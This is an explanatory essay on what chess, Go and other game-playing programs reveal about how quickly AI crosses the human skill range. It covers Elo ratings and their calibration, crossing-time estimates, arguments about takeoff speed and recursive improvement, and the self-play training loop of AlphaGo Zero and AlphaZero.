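# What superhuman game AI shows about skill ceilings and takeoff speed

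## The question and how playing strength is measured

Computer programs play chess, Go and many other board games far better than any human. The first programs played no better than beginners, and because these games have fixed rules and an agreed result, people could measure how much the programs improved. Forecasters use this record to argue about how fast AI in general might pass human ability, how far beyond it AI could go, and whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI improves AI.

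Chess and Go seem to support opposite conclusions. Chess programs took about five decades to go from beginner level to a rating above every human's. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program, rated around 800, to 1957, and the first program rated above every human, Rybka 1.2 at 2902, to 2006. The starting point is uncertain because AI Impacts, a group that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasts, took it from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec and could not find Moravec's own source. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts goes by ratings, and one match win does not establish a higher rating.

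The comparable figure in Go is a few days. AlphaGo Zero, from the AI company DeepMind, began in 2017 with random moves and no human games to learn from. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. After 40 days it was stronger than "Master", the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* gives 36 hours as the time AlphaGo Zero took to surpass the Lee Sedol version.

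These figures measure different things. The 49 years in chess cover the field's whole history, including changes of hardware and many generations of programs, while the three days in Go cover a single training run by a team that had already built several versions of AlphaGo. People have still drawn large conclusions from both. In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used the slow, steady record of chess to question whether self-improving AI would take off at all, writing on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy center. Silver and Hassabis hoped that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero would carry over to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Some writers who expect AI to quickly surpass people have made Go their main example.

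These arguments involve three questions: how fast programs crossed and then exceeded the human range (the span from a beginner to the best human player), whether their gains then flattened, and what either answer implies about AI systems that do AI research.

### Good's argument and the terms of the debate

The last question goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He pointed out that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

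The process Good had in mind is now usually called recursive improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it across most kinds of work. Usage varies, but a takeoff over months or less generally counts as fast and one over decades as slow. A skill ceiling is the highest possible performance on a task. Most people reach the ceiling of noughts and crosses as children. In chess and Go the ceiling is perfect play, and it is much harder to tell how close engines have come to it.

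Good left open how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it. Growth can accelerate if each generation greatly improves the next, but if the improvements shrink quickly enough, growth can continue without an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treated Good's argument as a question about how fast a mind grows when it reinvests its cognitive work in itself. Felten doubted the same step because designing better machines might be like chess, where enormous increases in computing power produced only steady increases in rating.

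Nobody could observe the full process in 1965, so the argument has relied on analogies. Games appeal to both sides because there are long records of both the inputs (computing power, programmers' work, training) and the results. But rating lists cannot establish whether designing AI resembles playing chess in the relevant way.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a game-playing program, such as Stockfish in chess or KataGo in Go. Most strong engines combine search with evaluation.

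Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. A chess engine tries a move, then the opponent's answers, then its own answers to those, assuming each side picks its best move. The possibilities multiply too quickly to follow them all to the end of the game, so the engine has to leave most of them out. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which drops a line of play once it is provably no better than another. AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), concentrates on the moves its neural network rates as most promising. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a match while searching about 80 thousand chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

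Evaluation is an engine's estimate of which side has the better position. The engine needs this estimate because its search must stop before the end of the game. The 2016 version of Stockfish added up weighted features chosen by people, such as the pieces left on the board, pawn structure and king safety. Today a neural network usually supplies the estimate. The release notes for Stockfish 19, from September 2026, describe training on hundreds of billions of positions.

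Self-play is training in which a program learns from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves by combining a neural network with search. After the games, the training procedure adjusted the network to better predict the moves and the winner. The search then used the improved network to play slightly better games, and the cycle repeated. The program generated 4.9 million games in three days, according to Discover. This process looks like a small model of recursive improvement, although the program improved only its play and the researchers had designed its learning procedure.

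### What an Elo rating means

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

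expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When D = 0, the formula gives ½. For larger gaps, it gives the values below, shown next to those in the official conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation.

| Difference D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score | FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 0.100 | 91% | 92% |
| 720 | 0.016 | 98% | 99% |

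The small disagreements arise because FIDE still uses Elo's original table, which is based on a bell curve, while the formula uses the very similar logistic curve. The last row is roughly the nominal gap between Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest rating any human has reached, and an engine listed at 3600. Taken at face value, this gap means Carlsen would score between one and two points in a hundred games, perhaps from three draws and 97 losses.

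After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). FIDE sets the constant K at 10 for players who have reached 2400, so a grandmaster gains 5 points for beating an equal and less than one for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

Each additional 400 points of difference in Elo rating multiplies the ratio between two players' expected scores by ten. A player who gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies their odds against any fixed opponent by the same factor each year, which is one reason people disagree about whether Elo is the right scale for progress.

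The formula also converts a score into a rating difference, but the meaning of that difference depends on the game. AlphaZero scored 64% in its 100-game chess match against Stockfish, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. In Go, where there were no draws, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 points. The unbeaten chess match therefore produced only a slightly larger rating difference than the 60–40 result in Go. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale. A 100-point gain in chess should therefore not be treated as the same advance as a 100-point gain in Go.

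The rating formula gives no finite difference for a score of 100–0, as in AlphaGo Zero's match. FIDE calls the difference "necessarily indeterminate" and enters 800 as a notional value. DeepMind's chart nevertheless places the final AlphaGo Zero above 5,000 and the Lee Sedol version at about 3,700. With a gap of 1,300 points, the formula predicts that the weaker program would win roughly one game in 1,800. A gap that large has to be estimated through opponents of intermediate strength, and errors can build up from one comparison to the next.

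### Why ratings from different lists do not match

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a group leaves all the predictions the same. FIDE describes its own scale as "an arbitrary one". Ratings can be compared within a pool of players who meet regularly, directly or through common opponents, but not between two pools that never meet, because their scales have no common zero.

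Human players and engines now form such separate pools. The figures used to date when engines overtook humans in chess come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tested programs against one another for decades. SSDF explained in its FAQ that ratings based only on games among computers are valid only among those computers. To tie the ratings to the human scale, its members arranged several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments. Even so, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered the whole list seven times between 1985 and 2000, by a total of about 280 points. It made the last and largest reduction, of 100 points, because the top programs' ratings looked too high compared with human ratings.

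Without that correction, the leading program on the list would have passed Kasparov's peak rating of 2851 by the end of 2002 instead of in 2006. A four-year error is tolerable when describing a slow climb over 49 years, but it would be serious when estimating how long programs spent near the world champion's level.

Lowering every rating by the same amount may not be the right correction. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer-chess forum, Tomic (2000) argued that the list rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. The programs all relied on much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics and carefully tuned opening books, and Tomic thought this made the differences between them larger than they would be against people. If that is right, the gap between an engine rated 3600 and one rated 2900 would be smaller if both were rated on games against people.

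Lists that contain only engines also disagree with each other. The volunteers behind the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) keep several. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and 264 points lower, at 3829, on Chess324, a list with a different set of shuffled starts. Six months earlier, *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)*, also by Banks, put Stockfish 18 at 4103 on the Fischer random list. The ten-point fall is within the margin of error and came from new games and new opponents, since the release had not changed. Banks advises readers to consult other lists as well.

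The method used to calculate ratings can also affect them. A contributor to the forum thread *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* found that, for engines at the level of strong human amateurs, CCRL's ratings were perhaps 200 to 250 points higher than those of a rival list, CEGT. The contributor attributed the gap to the different programs the two groups use to calculate ratings from game results.

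Ratings also depend on the conditions of play. Under FIDE's rules, each player must have at least two hours for a game if either is rated 2400 or more. CCRL's Fischer random games allow the equivalent of two minutes for 40 moves on a particular Intel processor. More time or a faster machine lets an engine search further, so its rating depends on the program, the hardware and the time allowed. These effects can be hard to separate. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 a year later, when a new version of Rybka arrived together with a move from an old Athlon machine to a quad-core processor. "Superhuman" therefore has a definite meaning only as "stronger than the best human under stated conditions of play".

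Developers' own figures need similar care. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 gains up to 44 points in tests against version 18, or an expected score of about 56%. Adding those points to a CCRL rating would again mix ratings from two pools.

Engines clearly rank above humans despite these uncertainties. The known corrections and disagreements range from 100 to about 280 points, while the nominal gap between engines and the best human exceeds 700. The size of the lead is far less certain, because top players and leading engines now play each other too rarely to measure it precisely.

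The gap between engines and humans can also be measured without rating lists, by asking how large a handicap would make the contest even. When the Stockfish team released version 11 in 2020, it estimated that the engine, running on an ordinary four-core computer, could give the human champion a thousand times as much thinking time and still be "on par". If the champion had FIDE's minimum of two hours, Stockfish would have about seven seconds for the whole game. The estimate did not come from a match, but it expresses the gap as a ratio of thinking times, which does not depend on where a rating list sets its zero.

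## How long programs took to cross the range of human skill

The human range in chess runs from a rating of about 800, typical of an adult newcomer, to Carlsen's 2882. Both endpoints are partly arbitrary. Some newcomers play worse than 800, and AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record would probably be lower if top players had no engines to learn from. Go players start at 30 kyu, count down to 1 kyu, and then rise through the amateur and professional dan grades to 9 dan professional.

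Yudkowsky has argued that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of mice or chimpanzees, so the distance from a village idiot to Einstein should be tiny on any scale that also includes a mouse. If so, AI might take decades to reach the level of an ordinary person and then pass the greatest thinkers almost at once. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) illustrates this with an AI that equals an ordinary person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein the next day.

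A few games offer a check on the claim, and most of them count against it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, gives more than 30 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for draughts, or checkers. For StarCraft, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army in real time, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, although its dates are only 20 years apart. Grace's earlier essay, *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), mentions a figure for backgammon in passing and adds that poker seemed to have progressed in a similar way.

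| Game | Start | End | Years | What counts as the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | A rating above every human's |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | Beating the top-ranked player |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Six draws with the world champion |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 | Beating a strong professional |
| Backgammon | no date given | about 1995–2002 | about 20 | Playing better than the best humans |
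| Poker | no date given | 2015 | no estimate | Near-perfect play in one two-player version |

The evidence behind these rows varies a great deal. For chess, AI Impacts chose between Moravec's graph and another unsourced graph, which puts a machine above 1000 around 1950. It used Moravec's later date, partly to avoid exaggerating how long programs took to cross the human range. The first complete chess program also dates from 1957 and is probably the one that Moravec rated at 800. If so, chess programs played at a beginner's level as soon as they could play a whole game, and spent almost no time below the human range.

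The starting date is the least certain part of the Go estimate because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The evidence that they could beat beginners by 1987 consists of informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, and from a Go wiki. Since 1987 is the latest plausible date, the crossing may have taken longer, up to the 49 years between the first Go program (1968) and AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie (2017).

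Grace supports the 2017 end date with a calculation. A version of AlphaGo from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. This follows from the Elo formula only if an advantage over another program holds equally against a human. Progress within those decades was also uneven. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a jump that forecasters still argue about.

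The draughts figure rests on accounts in Wikipedia that AI Impacts found inconsistent. Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television in 1956, and according to a later history, it could easily defeat novices. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion, though Nealey did not win that title until 1966. The end date comes from the 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. AI Impacts concludes only that Chinook was close to the best player's level.

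StarCraft programs had not reached the top of the human range by the end date in the table. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa 5–0 in December 2018, but MaNa had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that in 2019 AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players in Europe, or about the top 135. The 2018 win is also hard to interpret. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, largely accepts the complaint that the program won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any person. The starting date is also uncertain because it comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots and refers to the original game, while AlphaStar played the sequel.

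Poker provides little evidence about how long programs took to cross the human range. The 2015 result covers only heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. AI Impacts left Texas hold'em off its list in *The range of human intelligence* because it had not studied the game enough.

### Chess under other criteria

Chess has enough dated results to show how much the crossing time depends on the chosen start and end points. Each cell below gives the number of years between a program first reaching the level in the left column and the event in the top row.

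| Starting level | Match win over the champion (1997) | Rating above every human's (2006) | Human help adds little or nothing (about 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, about 800 (1957) | 40 | 49 | 63 |
| Average tournament player, 1529 (1968) | 29 | 38 | 52 |
| Master, 2258 (1981) | 16 | 25 | 39 |
| First tournament win over a grandmaster (1988) | 9 | 18 | 32 |

Either nine or 63 years can be defended as the time chess programs took to cross the range of human skill. Much of the difference comes from the starting level. The bottom rows are relevant to forecasters who care about the step from competent professional to world's best, and the top row to those who care about the whole span from novice to champion.

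The date when chess programs passed the best humans depends on the hardware and the thinking time allowed. Deep Blue won its 1997 match by 3½–2½ on a machine with custom chess chips. That year, the highest Swedish rating for a program on an ordinary computer was only 2418. World champions still drew matches against commercially available programs, Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov twice in 2003. In a technical review, Günes and Lutz rate the special-purpose machine Hydra clearly above 3000, ahead of all humans, in 2004. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, and Kramnik lost a match to Deep Fritz 4–2 a year later. Match results and ratings therefore both indicate that programs passed the best humans at tournament games in about 2004 to 2006.

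Correspondence chess gives a much later date. Players send each other moves over months or years, and the rules let them consult engines. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster whose ordinary tournament rating never exceeded 2128, beat Hydra 2–0 over six months with engine help. He told Lutzenberger, in *Adams can beat Hydra!*, that the extra time had not helped the machine, because in quiet positions it did not correct a mistaken plan by calculating further. He thought Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, might draw 3–3 with a faster version of Hydra at tournament speed in London that year, but Adams lost 5½–½.

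That help makes the correspondence date hard to interpret. An article from the ICCF, the federation that runs correspondence chess, describes the great majority of players as already using chess software. Leonardo Ljubicic, then the new world champion, told The Washington Times (2016) that nobody could achieve a significant result without engines and databases. So there is little evidence of when engines passed unaided people at this speed, though the games do show roughly when people stopped improving on the engines they used.

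Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes that change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, engines of the time preferred to castle and keep an extra pawn, which led to a drawn endgame, but Edwards found a rook move that led to a won one. As late as 2017, Edwards beat the reigning Russian champion with a prepared move that seemed at first to lose a piece. Neural-network engines have since removed most of these opportunities for human insight. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Some strong events now end with every game drawn.

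A participant in the forum thread *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine* (2021) similarly said that strong players with engines could no longer regularly beat a top engine running alone. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the essayist Gwern Branwen had predicted that this stage would arrive between 2011 and 2020. He called it "ultrahuman", meaning that no person can improve the machine's results. The table's date of 2020 is a rough estimate from this evidence. A run of draws between players who all use engines cannot prove that the people contribute nothing.

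### Field time, project time and training time

Forty-nine years, twelve years and four hours have all served as measures of how quickly computers mastered chess. They come from three different clocks.

Field time is the calendar time between the first program to reach one skill level and the first to reach a higher one. It includes time spent on abandoned ideas and years when few people worked on the problem. The AI Impacts figures all measure field time.

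Project time covers one team's work. The Deep Blue line began in 1985, and Coding Horror's *Chess* gives its search speed as 50,000 positions per second in that year and 200 million in 1997, a 4,000-fold increase. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* says that two of the team, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, had worked on the earlier machines ChipTest and Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University, and that IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time in August 1996 to work on the machine's chess knowledge. But the team did not have to cross the whole human range. It could draw on three decades of other people's work, and ChipTest was already performing at about 2500 in a 1988 tournament.

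Training time is the length of a single run in which a program learns. AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and overtook Stockfish after four hours. In that time it played 44 million games against itself, or about 3,000 a second (Crowder, 2018, *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*). A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaStar, whose training began from human games, took just over six weeks to reach StarCraft's Grandmaster rank, according to Kotaku Australia.

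A takeoff forecast concerns the best AI in the world at successive dates, so the relevant measure is field time. The fast training runs of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did not take the field from human to superhuman play in days, because superhuman programs already existed. Another version of AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie before AlphaGo Zero appeared, and chess engines had outranked every human for eleven years when AlphaZero appeared.

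The time it took past programs to cross the human range needs adjusting before it can be used as a forecast. People did the research on chess programs, at human speed, and hardware improved at the computer industry's pace. AI Impacts accepts that recursive improvement could make the time scale much shorter, but argues that the size of the human range relative to the range below it would still be informative. On that view, it would be better to base a forecast on an amount of progress, such as the number of doublings in computing power, than on a number of years.

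The other measures of time bear on narrower questions. Training time limits how soon researchers, human or artificial, can find out whether a new design works. It also affects how much warning people get. If one run takes a system from below human level to far above it, and no earlier system performed at a level in between, people see no intermediate stage. Project time affects whether a single developer could pull ahead of everyone else.

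### Grace's argument for a slow crossing

In January 2015, before any program had beaten a Go professional in an even game, Grace used the game records to argue that AI in general would also need considerable time to cross the human range. The argument has four premises:

1. In chess, Go, backgammon and apparently poker, programs moved through the human range over decades.
2. Other skills, such as translation and driving, also seemed to be improving gradually. The clearest fast crossings were in easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.
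3. If general AI combines many skills that cross the range at different times, its overall performance should not rise much more abruptly than the separate skills do.
4. It is not clear that a more general method should progress faster than narrow ones.

Grace concluded that general AI would take some time to get from barely employable to at least the level of an AI researcher.

The later AI Impacts figures support the claim about games, but the six cases are not independent. Chess, draughts and Go are all two-player board games, and programmers worked on them in overlapping decades with the same improving computers. Grace conceded that the games were similar enough that they could all be exceptions. Outside games, the times vary more. The shortest in the summaries by AI Impacts (2020) is three years, for image classification to go from untrained to trained human level.

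The claim about combining skills holds if overall performance is something like an average, because averaging many S-shaped curves that rise in different years gives a gentler slope than any one of them. The claim fails for a job that requires every skill at once, because the system is of little use until it gains the last skill, and then its usefulness can jump. It also fails if one general method improves many skills together, because they then cross the human range at the same time. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the fourth, for which Grace offers the least support.

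One of Grace's two doubts about the comparison was that hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, whereas general AI might advance through better algorithms or more data. A commenter on Slate Star Codex explained that hardware would produce steady progress because the number of positions multiplies with each extra move of depth, so exponential growth in computing power let older programs search only a constant number of moves deeper each decade.

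As a rough check, Grace's own figures put the gain from doubling a chess program's hardware at 30 to 60 Elo points. The climb from 800 to 2902 in 49 years averages 43 points a year. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware would account for 15 to 30 of those points, or about 35% to 70%. This assumes a constant gain per doubling, which is unlikely to be exactly right, but it suggests that hardware and software both contributed substantially. Another commenter on Alexander's post noted that chess programmers had decades of rapidly improving chips, and suggested that a field without that advantage might move even more slowly.

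Grace's other doubt was that the methods people use to think may gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Grace's estimate of the human gain starts from a correlation of about 1/3 between brain size and intelligence. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so doubling it is an increase of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying by 1/3 gives a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence, which Grace converts to about 300 Elo points. At that rate, seven doublings would cover the 2,100 points from beginner to champion, while a chess program that gained 30 to 60 points per doubling would need 35 to 70 doublings.

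If AI scaled like that, it could cross the human range far more quickly than chess engines did. But Grace describes each of the correlations behind the estimate as problematic. The estimate also extrapolates from people whose brains differ in size by about 10% to a brain twice the size, and it assumes that the extra size causes the extra intelligence. AI Impacts argues for caution about such inferences because harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve the brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse but does not show how to make a better one. This argument also weakens Yudkowsky's inference that the range of human ability is narrow because human brains are similar.

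A reader commenting on Grace's essay notes that a beginner and a champion differ not only in general ability but also by many years of practice. Ignoring the difference in practice, the reader argues, is like training a language model further on British history and counting the improvement as a difference in general intelligence. A forecast of how quickly AI will cross the range of general ability should compare people with equal training, which chess ratings do not do.

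If two standard deviations of intelligence are worth 300 Elo points, as in Grace's conversion, a person four standard deviations above average (about one in 30,000) would be rated about 600 points above an equally trained average person. That is less than a third of the distance from beginner to champion. Between 1995 and 2006, the leading program on the Swedish list gained the last 600 points it needed to pass the human record. On this basis, the relevant crossing took about eleven years instead of 49. The conversion relies on a published estimate that Grace calls "unjustified", so the eleven years are only illustrative, but they would still be much longer than the months of a fast takeoff.

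The objection is also limited, because an AI that replaces researchers has to match people with years of training. So the gap between untrained and trained people still matters, unless the AI has already acquired the equivalent of that training by the time it reaches ordinary human ability. Chess programs had not, so their makers had to supply opening books, evaluation rules and search methods made for chess.

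Alexander suggested another reason why chess might be unusual. The brain evolved for other purposes, so playing chess may be like owning a powerful gaming computer but being able to do arithmetic only with a calculator built inside Minecraft. Most of the brain's power would then be unavailable for chess, and the best players would be those who manage to use more of it. This would fit the fact that the first complete chess program already played like a human beginner. It would also suggest that the range of human skill is narrower in tasks for which the brain is well adapted. Alexander doubted this because self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best, even though driving relies on abilities that evolution should have favored.

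## How self-play improves a program and where the loop stops

The self-play loop behind AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero explains both their fast early gains and much of their later slowdown.

### One round of the loop

The fullest account of the method comes from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. Each round has four steps:

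1. The neural network takes a Go position as input and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus a pass). The other is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

2. The program runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each simulation follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program carries the value back along the path. At every fork, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

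   Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the probability the network gives that move, and c sets how much the search explores. At first the search mostly follows P, but Q counts for more as visits accumulate.

3. The program plays a move that received many simulations, and continues in this way, for both sides, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. For the first 30 moves it chooses at random in proportion to the number of simulations, so that the games differ.

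4. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The aim is to make its move probabilities p match each move's share of the simulations, π, and to make its estimate v match the result z. The procedure minimizes (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights that discourages memorizing.

AlphaGo Zero generated 25,000 games per round, so its three-day run of 4.9 million games lasted about 200 rounds. A new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it, a lead of at least 35 Elo points. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

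### Why search finds better moves than the network

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search starts by following A, but a few moves later it finds a reply that captures a large group of stones. A's average value falls, so the simulations shift to B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations and A with 240, the training targets for the two moves become 75% and 15%. After training, the network is more likely to favor B immediately, in this position and in similar ones, and the next search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

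The search applies the same network to many later positions instead of one. Positions near the end of a game are usually easier to judge, and once the game is over the rules give the exact result. Silver and colleagues add that errors in separate evaluations tend to cancel out when the search averages them. An error that the network makes in every similar position would not cancel out, but the result of the finished game helps to correct it, because the rules determine the winner whatever the network predicted.

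After the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. The network without search was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. Training had stored in the network's weights much of what the earlier program had to work out by search.

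A smaller chess project, described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), kept one network fixed and varied only the number of search visits allowed per move. Against the same opponent, the program scored 32% with 200 visits, 58% with 600 and 75% with 1,600. With 600 visits, it chose the same move as a 10,000-visit search in only 72% of positions. In the other 28%, the longer search would have given the network a different best move to learn.

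DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was stronger at first, but the self-trained program was beating it within 24 hours, even though the human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves after three days (54% correct against 49%). The human games stayed the same throughout training, whereas self-play gives an improving network better moves to learn from for as long as the search can find them.

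### The learning curves

The table gives the main results for both programs. "AlphaGo Lee" is the version that beat Lee Sedol, and "AlphaGo Master" is the version that won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Elmo was the champion shogi program.

| Run | Program overtaken | Time to overtake it | Length of run | Match after the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
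| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | AlphaGo Master | about 21 days | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 12 hours | 91% of games won against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 13 days | 61% of games won against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

The AlphaZero figures come from the final paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in 2018. The 2017 preprint gave much shorter times for Go, eight hours to pass AlphaGo Lee and 34 hours for the whole run.

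AlphaGo Zero's play changed as it trained. After three hours, it focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. Only much later did it learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn in their first lessons.

Training times such as nine hours or three days depend on how many machines DeepMind could run at once as well as on how hard the game was to learn. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network, but only four TPUs and 44 ordinary processor cores to play its matches. Generating the training games on those four TPUs would have taken about 15 months for chess and 44 years for Go. AlphaGo Zero used 64 graphics processors to train its network and played on four TPUs, compared with AlphaGo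 Lee's 48. It took about 0.4 seconds per move in self-play. If an average game lasted 200 moves, about 1,500 games must have been in progress at any moment of the three-day run.

Progress slowed in the later part of the runs. In chess, AlphaZero matched Stockfish less than halfway through its run, yet it scored only 57% in the final match, a lead of about 50 Elo points. The many draws pulled that score toward 50%, and the match allowed far more thinking time than the games used to plot the learning curve.

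The larger AlphaGo Zero needed about 21 days to reach AlphaGo Master's level. After 19 more days it finished 327 Elo points ahead, at 5,185 against 4,858. Its 89–11 match win over Master implies a similar lead of about 360 points. How much of this lead came from the last 19 days is unclear, because the learning curve was measured at 0.4 seconds per move and the final ratings allowed five. Ratings from games between successive versions can also exaggerate progress. Silver and colleagues included results against human players in the final ratings because AlphaGo's numbers would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

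A program that improves less each day is not necessarily approaching a ceiling. In simpler games such as Hex and Connect Four, ratings rise with the logarithm of training compute, according to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), so each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. With a fixed set of machines, the 20 days from day 20 to day 40 would add only as much as the single day from day 1 to day 2.

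### What flattens the curve

Four things can limit how well a program plays: the size of its network, the compute it uses on each move, the variety of positions in its training games, and perfect play. A bigger run can support a larger network and longer searches. It does less to increase the variety of positions, and nothing can improve results once play is perfect.

Network size probably mattered a great deal for AlphaGo Zero. At the end of the 40-day run, the program was still more than 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than without it, so the search was still producing much better moves for the network to train on. The limit seems to have been the network's capacity to reproduce in one evaluation what the search found over many.

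Neumann and Gros note in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both improved only minimally late in training. If the pattern they found in Connect Four and Pentago also holds for chess, shogi and Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached higher ratings in the same training time. They warn that it may not, because chess, shogi and Go are much larger games and work differently. DeepMind's two runs don't isolate the effect of network size, since the second used a larger network and also lasted longer.

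A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, which leaves time for fewer simulations. More compute per move gives better training targets, but the program then plays fewer games. The 2026 chess project dealt with this by limiting searches to 300 visits at first and raising the limit to 800 as the network improved. A program can also search for longer after training ends. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that in Hex, extra compute during play could make up for less compute in training, at a predictable rate. A flat training curve therefore shows the limit for a given search budget, and the same network may play better with more time.

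Variety is harder to add, because playing more games from the normal starting position mostly produces more of the positions that the program already tends to reach. The network learns only from positions that occur in its games, so a program that always prefers certain openings gets little training on what follows from the others. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search, with a weight of 25%, to give unlikely moves a chance of being tried. But every AlphaZero game still began from the normal starting position. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes programs that start games from other positions. KataGo begins some games after a few randomly chosen moves or from altered positions out of earlier games, and Go-Exploit begins them from stored positions. KataGo's approach speeds up training,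 especially in the early stages.

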